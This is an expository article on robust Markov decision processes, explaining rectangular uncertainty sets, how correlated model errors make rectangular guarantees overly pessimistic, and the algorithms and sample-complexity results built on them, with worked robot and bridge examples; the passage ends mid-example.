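# Correlated Model Errors and the Limits of Rectangular Robustness Guarantees

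## What is a robust policy, and what does it mean for model errors to be independent?

Robust planning is the study of how to choose actions when the model used to choose them may be wrong. A program that steers a warehouse robot or schedules a patient's treatments usually works out its behaviour on a model, either a simulator or a table of probabilities from past records, and then acts in a world that differs from it. A robust planner considers a whole set of models that could be true and looks for the behaviour whose worst expected performance across the set is highest. If the true model lies in the set, expected performance is guaranteed to be no lower than that computed figure. Most of the efficient methods for computing such guarantees assume rectangularity, meaning that the model's error in one situation places no limit on its error in any other. However, many modelling errors share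 a cause and are therefore correlated.

### Decisions, chance and policies

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution over the states, and a transition kernel P. The kernel gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, for every s, a and s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

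The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use a three-state example small enough to solve by hand. The states are a start, a good state G and a bad state B. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. G and B both lead back to the start whatever the action, so only the choice at the start matters. Action a₁ leads from the start to G with probability p and to B otherwise, while action a₂ leads to G with probability 1 − p and to B otherwise.

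A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary deterministic policy, assigns one fixed action to each state ("always a₁ at the start"). A stationary randomized policy assigns a probability to each action in each state and draws a new action at every visit. A history-dependent policy may use all the states visited and actions taken so far. Grand-Clément points out practical drawbacks of history-dependent and randomized policies. Histories take storage, and it is awkward to explain to practitioners in a hospital that a random number generator picked the treatment.

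To rank policies one needs a single number, and the usual choice is the discounted return,

R(π, P) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function v(s) is the return from state s onward, and R is the average of v over the starting distribution. In the example, with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the start is worth about 3.79 under "always a₁", G about 4.41 and B about 3.41. G gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the start one step later, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 3.79 ≈ 4.41. Dynamic programming solves sequential problems using equations like this, which relate each state's value to the values of its successors, and it does so efficiently when the kernel is known.

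### The worst case and the adversary

Now suppose that nobody knows p. In general the planner has a nominal model, the kernel it starts from, and an uncertainty set U, the kernels it treats as possible. U might hold every kernel whose entries lie within some margin of the nominal ones. The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest R(π, P) over the kernels in U, and computing it for one fixed policy goes by the name of policy evaluation. The robust problem is to find

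max over policies π of [ min over kernels P in U of R(π, P) ].

A robust policy, in the strict sense, is a policy that attains this maximum.

Researchers often read the inner minimum as a move in a game. The planner announces a policy, and an adversary, often called "nature", responds with the kernel in U under which that policy performs worst. The adversary need not exist, but the game is useful because it turns questions about the shape of U into questions about what the adversary may do. In the basic version, the adversary is static, meaning it picks one kernel before the run and keeps it, while a time-varying adversary may change the kernel at each step.

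Let x be the probability that a stationary policy plays a₁ in the example. The chance of reaching G is xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), and the return is that chance multiplied by γ/(1 − γ²), which is about 4.74. If p may be either 0 or 1, always playing a₁ has a worst-case return of zero, because the adversary can set p = 0, and always playing a₂ has the same worst case at p = 1. The best stationary policy plays each action with probability ½ and gets 2.37 for either p. A history-dependent policy can do much better. It picks its first action at random, infers from the result which action is better, and plays that action from then on, for a worst-case return of about 4.29. This gain depends on U containing only the two extreme kernels. If U also contains p = ½, the adversary can choose it and make both actions equivalent, so there is nothing to learn and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

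Robustness reduces reward on the nominal model. Iyengar (2002), in the technical report *Robust dynamic programming*, measured this loss on simulated stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the only decision is when to quit a random process. At a 95 percent confidence level, the robust policy gave up roughly 15 percent of the nominal reward, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar called these runs preliminary. The results also depend on treating the uncertainty in each row of the transition table, and so in each state, separately. The worst case therefore lets each state's error be as bad as possible regardless of the errors in other states.

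### Rectangular uncertainty sets

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over the states,

U = U(s₁) × U(s₂) × … × U(sₙ),

where U(s) contains the possible transitions out of state s, for all its actions jointly. One assembles a kernel from such a set by taking any member of U(s₁), any member of U(s₂) and so on, and no choice restricts another. The set is sa-rectangular if the product runs over state-action pairs, so that even two actions in the same state have separate errors. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set that links the transitions of different states is non-rectangular.

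The name comes from geometry, where the points (x, y) with x between a and b and y between c and d fill a rectangle because the range of possible y values is the same for every x. On a slanted line, fixing x also fixes y. Equivalently, a set of kernels is s-rectangular if combining the rows for any group of states from one kernel in the set with the remaining rows from another always produces a kernel that is also in the set.

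Grand-Clément gives a visual check for models drawn as diagrams with parameters written on the arrows. The set is s-rectangular if no parameter appears in the transitions out of two different states and no constraint ties the parameters of different states together. A cap on the total error across all states breaks rectangularity even without a shared parameter, because a large error in one state leaves less room for error in the others. In the three-state example, the set is s-rectangular because a₁ and a₂ both leave the start state, but it is not sa-rectangular because p governs both actions.

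In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues put three different sets on one small model. State s₀ has two actions, which lead to s₁ with probabilities u and w. State s₂ has one action, which leads back to s₀ with probability z.

| Constraints on u, w and z | What they link | Type of set |
|---|---|---|
| each anywhere in [0.1, 0.9] | nothing | sa-rectangular |
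| u in [0.1, 0.4], w = 2u, z in [0.1, 0.9] | the two actions of s₀ | s-rectangular |
| u in [0.1, 0.4], w = 2u, z = u | s₀ and s₂ | non-rectangular |

Sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets differ in what the adversary knows when it moves. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) explains that with an sa-rectangular set, nature in effect sees the action before choosing the transition probabilities, while with an s-rectangular set it must choose them first. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, action a yields 50 with probability q and 100 otherwise, action b yields 100 with probability q and 50 otherwise, and q lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An adversary that sees the action sets q to 0.9 against a and 0.1 against b, so the expected reward is 55 either way. If the adversary must fix q beforehand, a policy that picks between the actions with a fair coin has an expected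 reward of 75 for every q. The adversary still knows the policy, but not how the coin will land. A planner who treated the two errors as separate would ignore that both depend on the same q and report 55.

Errors in two states are independent, in the sense used here, if learning one would not rule out any values of the other. This differs from statistical independence because an uncertainty set lists what is possible without assigning probabilities. Two errors can be strongly correlated statistically while every combination of their values remains possible, and the set of combinations is then still a rectangle. Sampling error often fits this definition of independence reasonably well. When each state's estimate comes from separate observations, a separate margin around each is a natural choice. Rectangularity lets one find the worst kernel state by state, which allows dynamic programming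 to carry over to the robust problem.

### Where the assumption came from

Robust MDPs were studied before they had that name. In 1973, Satia and Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, using sets that Grand-Clément classes as sa-rectangular, and noticed the resemblance to Lloyd Shapley's two-player stochastic games. Later work called them MDPs with imprecisely known parameters. The term "rectangularity" comes from economics, where Epstein and Schneider used it in a 2001 working paper, published in 2003, on decision makers who hold several probability distributions at once and must plan over many periods. Iyengar took the term from them and, in a report whose journal version is Iyengar (2005), called it "a sort of independence assumption". Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) independently reached a similar formulation, published in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with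 Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Accounts differ on how clearly they saw the role of the assumption. Iyengar complains in the report that their 2002 draft, on aircraft routing, overlooked it, whereas Ou and Bi credit both Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui with stressing it in their 2005 papers. The name "s-rectangular" is due to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), though Le Tallec had written "state-rectangular" in 2007. Wiesemann and colleagues also built the uncertainty set from an observed history so that it contains the true kernel with a probability fixed in advance, called the set's coverage. The policy's return then equals or exceeds its worst-case return with at least that confidence.

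### Errors with a common cause

Iyengar did not think the assumption was always appropriate. An appendix to the report shows it failing in a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem that Epstein and Schneider had discussed. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the decision maker learns first whether it is green and later its exact colour. The probabilities at both steps depend on the number of blue balls. With 15 blue balls, the chance that the ball is not green is 45/90, or 0.5. With 45 blue balls, the chance that a ball which is not green is red is 30/75, or 0.4. A rectangular set allows the adversary to use 15 for the first step and 45 for the second, which gives red a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the probability of red is known to be 1/3, whatever the number of blue balls, so no single urn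 fits the adversary's choice.

Physical models have the same problem. Suppose the designers of a wheeled robot planned its route in a simulator where the tyres skid on 5 turns in 100, but the real floor is more slippery and they skid on 15. If the route has forty corners, the kernel is wrong in all forty states where the robot turns, and for the same reason in each. This is called correlated misspecification, meaning model error in which one cause shifts the transitions of many states together. If the designers allow for any skid rate from 2 to 20 percent, the same parameter appears on the arrows out of all forty states, so the set of kernels fails the check by eye. It also fails the splicing test, because combining half the corners from the 2 percent kernel with half from the 20 percent kernel describes a floor that is dry in one aisle and greasy in the next, which the designers never meant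 to include.

Some errors are local, since floors sometimes have a wet patch at one corner. A realistic uncertainty set may need both a shared skid rate and small separate deviations around it, and the right size for each depends on the floor. Other causes are shared almost by definition. Suilen and colleagues mention a drone flying in uncertain weather, where the day's conditions determine the transition probabilities throughout the model.

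Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) generalized this pattern to a model in which every transition probability is a linear function of an uncertain matrix of common factors. They objected that the usual approach can produce highly conservative policies because it lets an adversary pick the worst case for each state independently. For the robot, the usual approach gives each corner its own skid rate, anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. The resulting set is the rectangular extension of the original one, which is the smallest rectangular set that contains it, and it has forty unknowns instead of one.

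## Why does independence between states make robust planning solvable?

Robust planning is usually far easier with forty separate unknown skid rates, one for each corner, than with a single unknown rate shared by all of them. The planner can work through separate rates one at a time, but a shared rate has to be considered across all the corners together. Policy evaluation is the simplest case, because the planner has already committed to a stationary policy π and only the adversary still has a choice to make.

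### The adversary's problem is itself an MDP

Write q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s under some kernel P:

q(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. If the adversary had also committed to P, the value of each state would be the average of q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities π(s, a). This is the ordinary Bellman equation. The line for state s contains the transitions out of s and no others. Transitions elsewhere matter to it only through the values v(s′).

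Grand-Clément uses this to build an MDP for the adversary with the same states as the original. The adversary's "actions" in state s are the members of U(s), the allowed transitions out of s. Its reward is the negative of the planner's expected reward, and the next state follows from π and the chosen transitions. A stationary deterministic policy in this new MDP picks one member of U(s) for every s. If U is s-rectangular, every such policy is a kernel in U, and every kernel in U is such a policy. This correspondence fails when U links the states. For example, if all forty corners must have the same skid rate, most ways of picking transitions for each corner separately give no kernel in U.

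Standard MDP theory now applies. As long as each U(s) is compact (closed and bounded, so that a minimum exists), some stationary deterministic policy is best for the adversary from every starting state at once. In terms of the original problem, a single kernel in U gives every state its lowest possible value, and these values solve the robust Bellman equation

v(s) = min over P(s) in U(s) of [ sum over a of π(s, a) q(s, a) ].

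The adversary can minimize state by state because it never faces a trade-off. Lowering the value of one state can only lower the values of the states that lead to it. A shared parameter can create a trade-off. For example, a slippery floor might slow the robot at most corners but help it slide out of a tight one, so no single skid rate would be worst for both. Against a stationary policy on a rectangular set, the adversary gains nothing by varying the model over time, because its problem is an MDP and therefore has a stationary optimum.

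### Why repeated updates converge

One can solve the robust Bellman equation by guessing values, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Suppose two guesses v and w differ by at most d in any state. Under a fixed kernel, their updates differ by at most γd, because each update averages the differences over next states and multiplies them by γ. The same bound holds after taking the minimum over kernels. Under the transitions that are worst for w, the update of v is at most γd above the robust update of w. The transitions that are worst for v give an equal or lower value, so the robust update of v is also at most γd above that of w. The same argument holds with v and w exchanged.

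Every update therefore brings any two guesses closer by a factor of γ or better, a property that mathematicians call contraction. Only one set of values can stay unchanged under such an update, and repeated updating approaches it from any start, with an error after t rounds of at most γᵗ times the initial error. A maximum over the policy's action probabilities preserves the bound too. Robust value iteration uses this to find a policy as well as evaluate one:

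new v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) in U(s) of [ sum over a of π(s, a) q(s, a) ].

Grand-Clément's contraction proof holds for any compact set, but what the limit means depends on whether the set is rectangular. On a linked set, the update at each state still ranges over every transition possible there, including those incompatible with the transitions picked at other states. The iteration then converges to the worst case over the rectangular extension, which is a valid lower bound but may be much too low. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which the method works in general.

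### Three rounds by hand

For example, suppose a robot is either moving or stuck, and the discount factor is γ = 0.5. When moving, it can drive fast for a reward of 4 or slowly for a reward of 3. It gets stuck with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7 if it drives fast, and between 0 and 0.1 if it drives slowly. When stuck, it earns nothing and frees itself with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Each of these three probabilities can take any value in its range regardless of the other two, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

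Start with both values at zero. In the first round the future is worth nothing, the adversary's choice makes no difference, and driving fast wins with 4. In the second round moving is worth 4 and being stuck 0, so the adversary picks the highest chance of getting stuck and the lowest chance of getting free:

- fast: 4 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0) = 4.6
- slow: 3 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0) = 4.8
- stuck: 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

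| Round | Fast, worst case | Slow, worst case | Value of moving | Value of stuck | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 5.625 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 5.07 | 5.21 | 5.21 | 1.45 | 0.425 |
| Limit | 5.5 | 5.625 | 5.625 | 1.875 | 0 |

The error at least halves each round because γ = 0.5. A planner who does not know the limit can still bound the distance to it. If an update changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the values before the update were within ε of the limit. The third round changed the values by at most 0.45, so the second-round values were off by at most 0.9. Their actual error was 0.875.

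If the planner had assumed the midpoint of each range, always driving fast would have been worth 6.48 and always driving slowly 5.83. The robust calculation favors driving slowly instead. It combines a 10 percent chance of getting stuck at low speed with a 50 percent chance of getting free, and it does not require checking whether one floor could produce both.

### When the best policy has to randomize

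The robot's robust policy is deterministic because the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. With such a set, the adversary minimizes q(s, a) separately for each action, whatever probabilities the policy assigns. The planner is then choosing a weighted average of fixed numbers, one per action, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Every compact sa-rectangular set therefore has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

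With an s-rectangular set, one choice by the adversary may affect several actions, and what is worst for one action can be good for another. This is why the best stationary policy in the three-state example was an even mixture. Learning from experience improved on it only when p had to be 0 or 1. Allowing every value in between makes the set convex, meaning any average of two kernels in the set is also in the set. For compact convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément proves that some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones, though it may have to randomize.

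Minimax theorems give conditions under which the order of moves in a game makes no difference. The long-run return R(π, P) does not have the shape these theorems require of a payoff, but the one-step payoff in a single state does, because it is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the transitions. The proof therefore applies a minimax theorem in each state and combines the results, which is possible because the planner and the adversary can both choose separately in every state. If the set is compact and s-rectangular but not convex, value iteration still finds the best stationary policy, but a history-dependent policy may do better.

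The best mixture is not always even. In another of Grand-Clément's examples γ = 0.5, and a process stays in its first state until it moves to a second, where it earns 1 per step forever. Action a₁ makes the move with probability p and a₂ with probability 1 − p, and a move made by a₂ earns an extra 1. Let x be the probability of playing a₁. The worst p is always 0 or 1, and the worst-case return is the smaller of

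4(1 − x)/(2 − x) and 2x/(1 + x).

Setting the two equal gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The guaranteed return is then about 0.85, whereas each action alone guarantees zero. The only optimal stationary policy is irrational even though all the inputs were simple fractions, which limits what exact algorithms can do with s-rectangular sets.

*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) derives the form of the mixture for s-rectangular sets in which a norm bounds the total deviation over all actions of a state. The optimal policy plays only actions whose value exceeds the robust value of the state. Their probabilities are equal under the L1 norm, which sums the absolute deviations, and proportional to the excess under the L2 norm, which is the usual straight-line distance.

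Suppose three actions have nominal values of 5, 4 and 1, and an L1 adversary can reduce any one of them by 2. The adversary can then lower the value of a mixture by at most 2 times the largest action probability. Playing the best action alone guarantees 5 − 2 = 3, while an even mixture of the best two guarantees 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. An even mixture of all three guarantees only about 2.67. This calculation assumes the uncertainty set is small enough that no deviation makes a transition probability negative.

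Whether a planner should want an s-rectangular set depends on the application. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider a shop that orders stock without knowing demand. An sa-rectangular adversary can pair large orders with low demand and small orders with high demand, although customers do not know what the shop ordered. Li and colleagues conclude that an s-rectangular set is more realistic. But such a set still lets the distribution of demand differ depending on whether the shelf holds five items or six. The sets they analyse also link the orders only through a shared budget for deviations, so demand can still depend on order size within that budget.

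### The cost of computing a robust policy

Each round of value iteration requires a small optimization in every state. With S states and A actions, an ordinary MDP update takes on the order of AS² operations. The simplest robust version for L1 sets solves each state's problem with a general linear-programming solver, whose worst-case running time grows with roughly the fourth power of S. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the solver with a method that starts from the nominal transitions and tracks how the worst-case transitions change as the permitted deviation grows. It handles sa-rectangular sets directly, and s-rectangular sets by reducing them to a series of sa-rectangular problems.

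Ho and colleagues also cut the number of rounds. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, tends to beat value iteration when γ is close to 1, but exact robust evaluation takes a lot of computation. Stopping each evaluation early reduces that computation, but several natural ways of doing so loop forever on some inputs. Their version provably converges for both kinds of rectangular set.

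The same researchers later covered more kinds of set in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026), which treats s-rectangular sets where all the actions of a state share one budget κ for deviations from the nominal transitions. Their algorithm tests whether the adversary can push the value of the state down to some level β. The adversary must bring every action down to β, since the planner would otherwise switch to an action that stayed above it. The algorithm finds the smallest deviation that achieves this for each action and adds these deviations up. If the total is within κ, the adversary can reach β. The algorithm repeats this test, halving the interval of possible levels each time, to find the value of the state.

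| How the set measures deviation | Cost of one update of all states | Extra factor over an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|---|
| weighted L1 norm | AS² log S | log S |
| weighted L2 norm | AS³ | S |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | AS² log A | log A |
| Burg entropy | AS² log A | log A |

The running times omit a logarithmic term for the desired accuracy. KL divergence compares two distributions through the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and Burg entropy is the same measure with the two distributions swapped. The previous best method for weighted L1 sets was slower by a factor of S. In experiments, the new algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver.

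Value iteration only approaches the answer. The strongest results for computing it exactly concern sa-rectangular sets with a fixed discount factor. They show that this takes strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the size of the model, however many digits its numbers have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proved this for sets that limit the largest deviation of any single probability. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) added L1 sets. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extended the result to weighted L1 sets, separate intervals around each probability, and Wasserstein sets, which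 measure how much probability has to move and how far.

These proofs also use contraction. The error shrinks by a factor of γ in every round, so after a fixed number of rounds it is too small for the worst action still in use to be chosen again. Each block of rounds therefore permanently eliminates at least one bad action, and there are only finitely many to eliminate.

Zhong and Ye also wrote the whole robust problem as a single linear program, for any sa-rectangular set described by linear constraints. In general, s-rectangular sets have no such program with rational coefficients, because their optimal policies may require irrational probabilities. For sa-rectangular L2 sets, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues showed that deciding whether the exact value reaches a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Whether that comparison can be done in polynomial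 time has been an open question since 1976. This difficulty affects only exact answers, and value iteration can still approximate the value to any desired accuracy.

### The number of samples needed

The analysis so far assumes that the planner knows the nominal kernel. In robust reinforcement learning, the planner usually has to estimate the kernel from simulator runs, and sample complexity is the number of simulated transitions it needs to bring the error in the robust value below ε. Sample complexity results take the size of the uncertainty set around the nominal kernel as given. More samples reduce the error in estimating the simulator's kernel, but they don't correct a wrong friction value in the simulator.

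Most of the theory assumes sa-rectangular sets. For those that bound the total variation distance (half the L1 distance) by δ, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) reports the best possible rate as, up to logarithmic factors,

SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × min{1/δ, 1/(1 − γ)}.

Larger sets can therefore need fewer samples. At γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1 requires a tenth as many as a radius of 0.01.

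S-rectangular sets are harder to analyse because the estimate has to be accurate for every randomized policy. The earlier bound for KL sets grew with S²A². Li and colleagues reduced this factor to SA, a thousandfold reduction for 100 states and 10 actions. Their bound still grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), while the known lower bound, for a related s-rectangular set, grows with at most the third. Their bound also contains the inverse of the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, so learning needs more data when some transitions are rare.

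Tasks without a natural end often use the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The sample bounds then depend on H, roughly the total advantage of starting in the best state rather than the worst. For sa-rectangular total-variation sets of radius σ, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that SA(H + σH²)/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) cover KL, total-variation and Wasserstein sets of both rectangular kinds in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. For KL sets, they require a small enough radius and a nominal model in which the states that matter in the long run can all reach one another. Under their bound, learning a near-optimal policy takes on the order of SAH²/(m²ε²) samples, where m is the smallest positive transition probability. A single transition with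 probability 0.001 therefore makes the factor 1/m² at least a million.

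## What changes when one error affects many states?

Robust value iteration ignores any links between states, which can make its guarantee on a linked set much too low when different states have different worst values of the shared parameter. Ignoring the links does not lower the guarantee when a single value is worst in every state.

### The rectangular extension

Take a set U of kernels and, for each state s, let U(s) contain the transitions out of s that occur in at least one of them. The s-rectangular extension of U is the product

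Rec_s(U) = U(s₁) × U(s₂) × … × U(sₙ).

The s-rectangular extension of a set U of transition kernels, Rec_s(U), contains every kernel formed by taking each state's transitions from a possibly different member of U. The sa-rectangular extension, Rec_sa(U), allows a different member for each state-action pair. Each extension is the smallest rectangular set of its type that contains U, because any such set must also contain the corresponding combinations.

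For example, in the non-rectangular set of Suilen and colleagues, u is between 0.1 and 0.4 for one action, w = 2u for the other action of the same state, and z = u in a different state. The s-rectangular extension keeps w = 2u but lets z take any value from 0.1 to 0.4. The sa-rectangular extension also lets w take any value from 0.2 to 0.8. Both extensions keep the range of each probability and remove only links between the probabilities.

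An extension can never improve the worst case, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Rec_s(U) contains U, and Rec_sa(U) contains Rec_s(U).
2. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so every policy π satisfies min over Rec_sa(U) of R(π, P) ≤ min over Rec_s(U) of R(π, P) ≤ min over U of R(π, P).

The inequality holds for each policy, so it also holds for the best guarantee that any policy achieves. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that robust policy evaluation on a linked set computes the middle of the three values if it minimizes once per state, and the lowest if it minimizes once per state-action pair.

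### Two bridges and a detour

Suppose a route crosses two bridges, and wind that makes the first easier to cross makes the second harder. A traveller crosses the first with probability t and the second with probability 1 − t, where t is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Crossing both is worth 1, failing at either is worth 0, and there is no discounting.

For a given t, the trip succeeds with probability t(1 − t). This probability is highest at t = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls on both sides, so the worst case is at either end of the range, where it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

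Dynamic programming works backwards from the second bridge. The lowest chance of crossing that bridge is 0.2, at t = 0.8, so the worst-case value of being there is 0.2. The lowest chance of crossing the first bridge is also 0.2, at t = 0.2, so the worst-case value of the whole trip is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This is the correct worst case for the rectangular extension, but it combines a wind of t = 0.2 at the first bridge with one of t = 0.8 at the second.

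Now add a detour that succeeds with probability 0.10. A planner who uses the rectangular extension compares 0.10 with 0.04 and takes the detour. With the link in place, the worst case for the bridges is 0.16, so they are the better choice. The rectangular planner's guarantee of 0.10 is true, but the bridges are more likely to succeed than the detour, by 0.06 to 0.15, for every t in the range the planner set out to guard against.

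The loss depends on how uncertain t is. If t lies within δ of 0.5, the linked worst case is 0.25 − δ², and the rectangular one is (0.5 − δ)². For small δ, the link makes the two errors nearly cancel. With δ = 0.05, the linked worst case is 0.0025 below the nominal 0.25, and the rectangular one is 0.0475 below it, a shortfall 19 times as large. The ratio between the two worst cases also grows along a route. Over five such pairs of bridges with the original range of t, the linked worst case is 1,024 times the rectangular one, although both are tiny.

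### When the link makes no difference

Suppose instead that the wind affects both crossings equally, so that the traveller gets across each bridge with the same probability t, between 0.8 and 1. The linked worst case is t = 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The rectangular extension allows a different probability for each bridge, but its worst case is also 0.8 for both, so the result is the same.

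| Task | Range of t | Linked worst case | Rectangular worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross both bridges, with chances t and 1 − t | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| cross both bridges, each with chance t | 0.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| cross one bridge, picked by a coin toss, with chances t and 1 − t | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In all three tasks the errors are perfectly dependent, since t fixes both probabilities. So the strength of the dependence doesn't determine how much the rectangular extension loosens the guarantee. That depends on whether the worst kernels for different states conflict. For a fixed policy and fixed rewards, the worst cases over U and over its rectangular extension agree exactly when a single kernel in U gives every state reachable under the policy its lowest value.

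If skidding only delays the warehouse robot, 20 percent is the worst skid rate at all forty corners, so forty separate rates give the same worst case as one shared rate. If sliding helped at even one tight corner, the worst rate there would be lower, and no single shared rate would be the worst at every corner.

Whether there is a conflict depends on the task as well as the uncertainty set. Suppose each run of the earlier bridge example starts at one of the two bridges, chosen by a coin toss, and the traveller crosses either bridge with the same probability t, between 0.8 and 1. If the first bridge gives a reward of 1 for crossing and the second gives a reward of 1 for being turned back, the expected reward is 0.5 for every t. The rectangular extension allows t to be 0.8 at the first bridge and 1 at the second, which lowers the worst case to 0.4. The same uncertainty set was harmless in the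 earlier example, where only the rewards and the start were different.

Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that if a compact convex set is not s-rectangular, its s-rectangular extension has a strictly lower worst case for some choice of rewards, policy, discount factor and starting distribution. The result allows rewards to depend on the next state, as in the bridge example. It does not hold for some linked model classes when rewards depend only on the current state and action. The result also requires convexity. In their nonconvex counterexample, two states have one unknown probability each, and the set contains the four corners of the unit square plus its centre. This set is not a rectangle, but the centre is never the only worst point, so the extension does not change the worst case.

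### Adversaries that change the kernel during a run

A static adversary must use the same t for both bridges. In a passage quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), Iyengar considered this the appropriate model for estimation error because the true transitions are fixed and the planner just doesn't know them exactly. But some parameters do change during a run, and a time-varying adversary may pick a new kernel from U at every step. Its power depends on what it knows when it picks, and Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases.

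| What the adversary sees before choosing | Equivalent static problem |
|---|---|
| past history, current state and current action | the sa-rectangular extension of U |
| past history and current state | the s-rectangular extension of U |
| past history only | none in general, unless U is already rectangular |

The equivalences hold for any compact set U, however tightly it links the states. Only the transitions out of the current state affect what happens next, so an adversary that knows the state can choose a kernel from U purely for those transitions, then choose a different kernel when the system reaches another state. Every kernel it uses belongs to U, but the transitions it applies in different states need not come from the same kernel. These combinations make up the s-rectangular extension. If the adversary also sees the action, it can choose a different kernel for each action in a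 state, which gives the sa-rectangular extension.

On the two-bridge route, this adversary sets t = 0.2 when the traveller reaches the first bridge and t = 0.8 at the second, so the trip succeeds with probability 0.04, as in the rectangular calculation. Against a stationary policy, the adversary gains nothing by also changing its choice between visits to the same state, so the worst case over all time-varying choices equals the worst case over fixed kernels in the extension.

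An adversary can be weaker if it has to choose before seeing the current state. In the coin-toss task, it doesn't know which bridge the traveller is facing, so the traveller's chance of success is 0.5 whatever the adversary does. If the adversary could see the bridge, that chance would fall to 0.2. But on the route over both bridges, not seeing the state doesn't weaken the adversary, because the traveller always reaches the bridges in the same order, so the adversary knows when to change t.

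Grand-Clément gives an example in which an adversary does much more damage by changing a parameter on a schedule than by keeping it fixed. A process moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One parameter, the same in both states, gives the probability that the next state is the first one. By alternating this parameter between 0 and 1, the adversary keeps the process moving and reduces the return to zero. If it has to keep one value throughout, the return at γ = 0.9 is at least 4.99. In general, an adversary that can't see the current state has to act on a belief about where the system is, so its problem is a partially observable MDP. The planner's best policy may then have to vary over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3, while the best policy overall guarantees 0.3125.

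These equivalences help in judging whether the rectangular extension suits an application. A wrong friction value in a simulator stays the same wherever the robot goes, so the extension is too pessimistic about it. If the grip changes over a shift as the floor gets wet and dries, a static set with one shared value would miss the change, but the extension covers it as long as the grip stays within the range. Weather around a drone fits neither model well, since the wind changes during the flight but doesn't respond to the drone's position.

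### What a policy can gain from memory

A kernel that stays fixed can be learned, which is why a policy with memory could guarantee 4.29 in Grand-Clément's three-state example, while the best stationary policy could guarantee 2.37. Because p is known to be either 0 or 1, a single trial is enough to determine its value.

The advantage disappears if the adversary can reset p between visits, because the last result then doesn't help predict the next. In that case, no policy guarantees more than 2.37. The uncertainty set here is s-rectangular, so the gain from memory comes from the set's two isolated kernels, not from any link between states.

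With a linked set, memory can help even when the set is convex. The bridges again have chances t and 1 − t, and a courier has two parcels to deliver, each worth 1. The first parcel has to go over both bridges. Whether or not it arrives, the courier then returns to the depot and takes the second parcel over one bridge of their choice.

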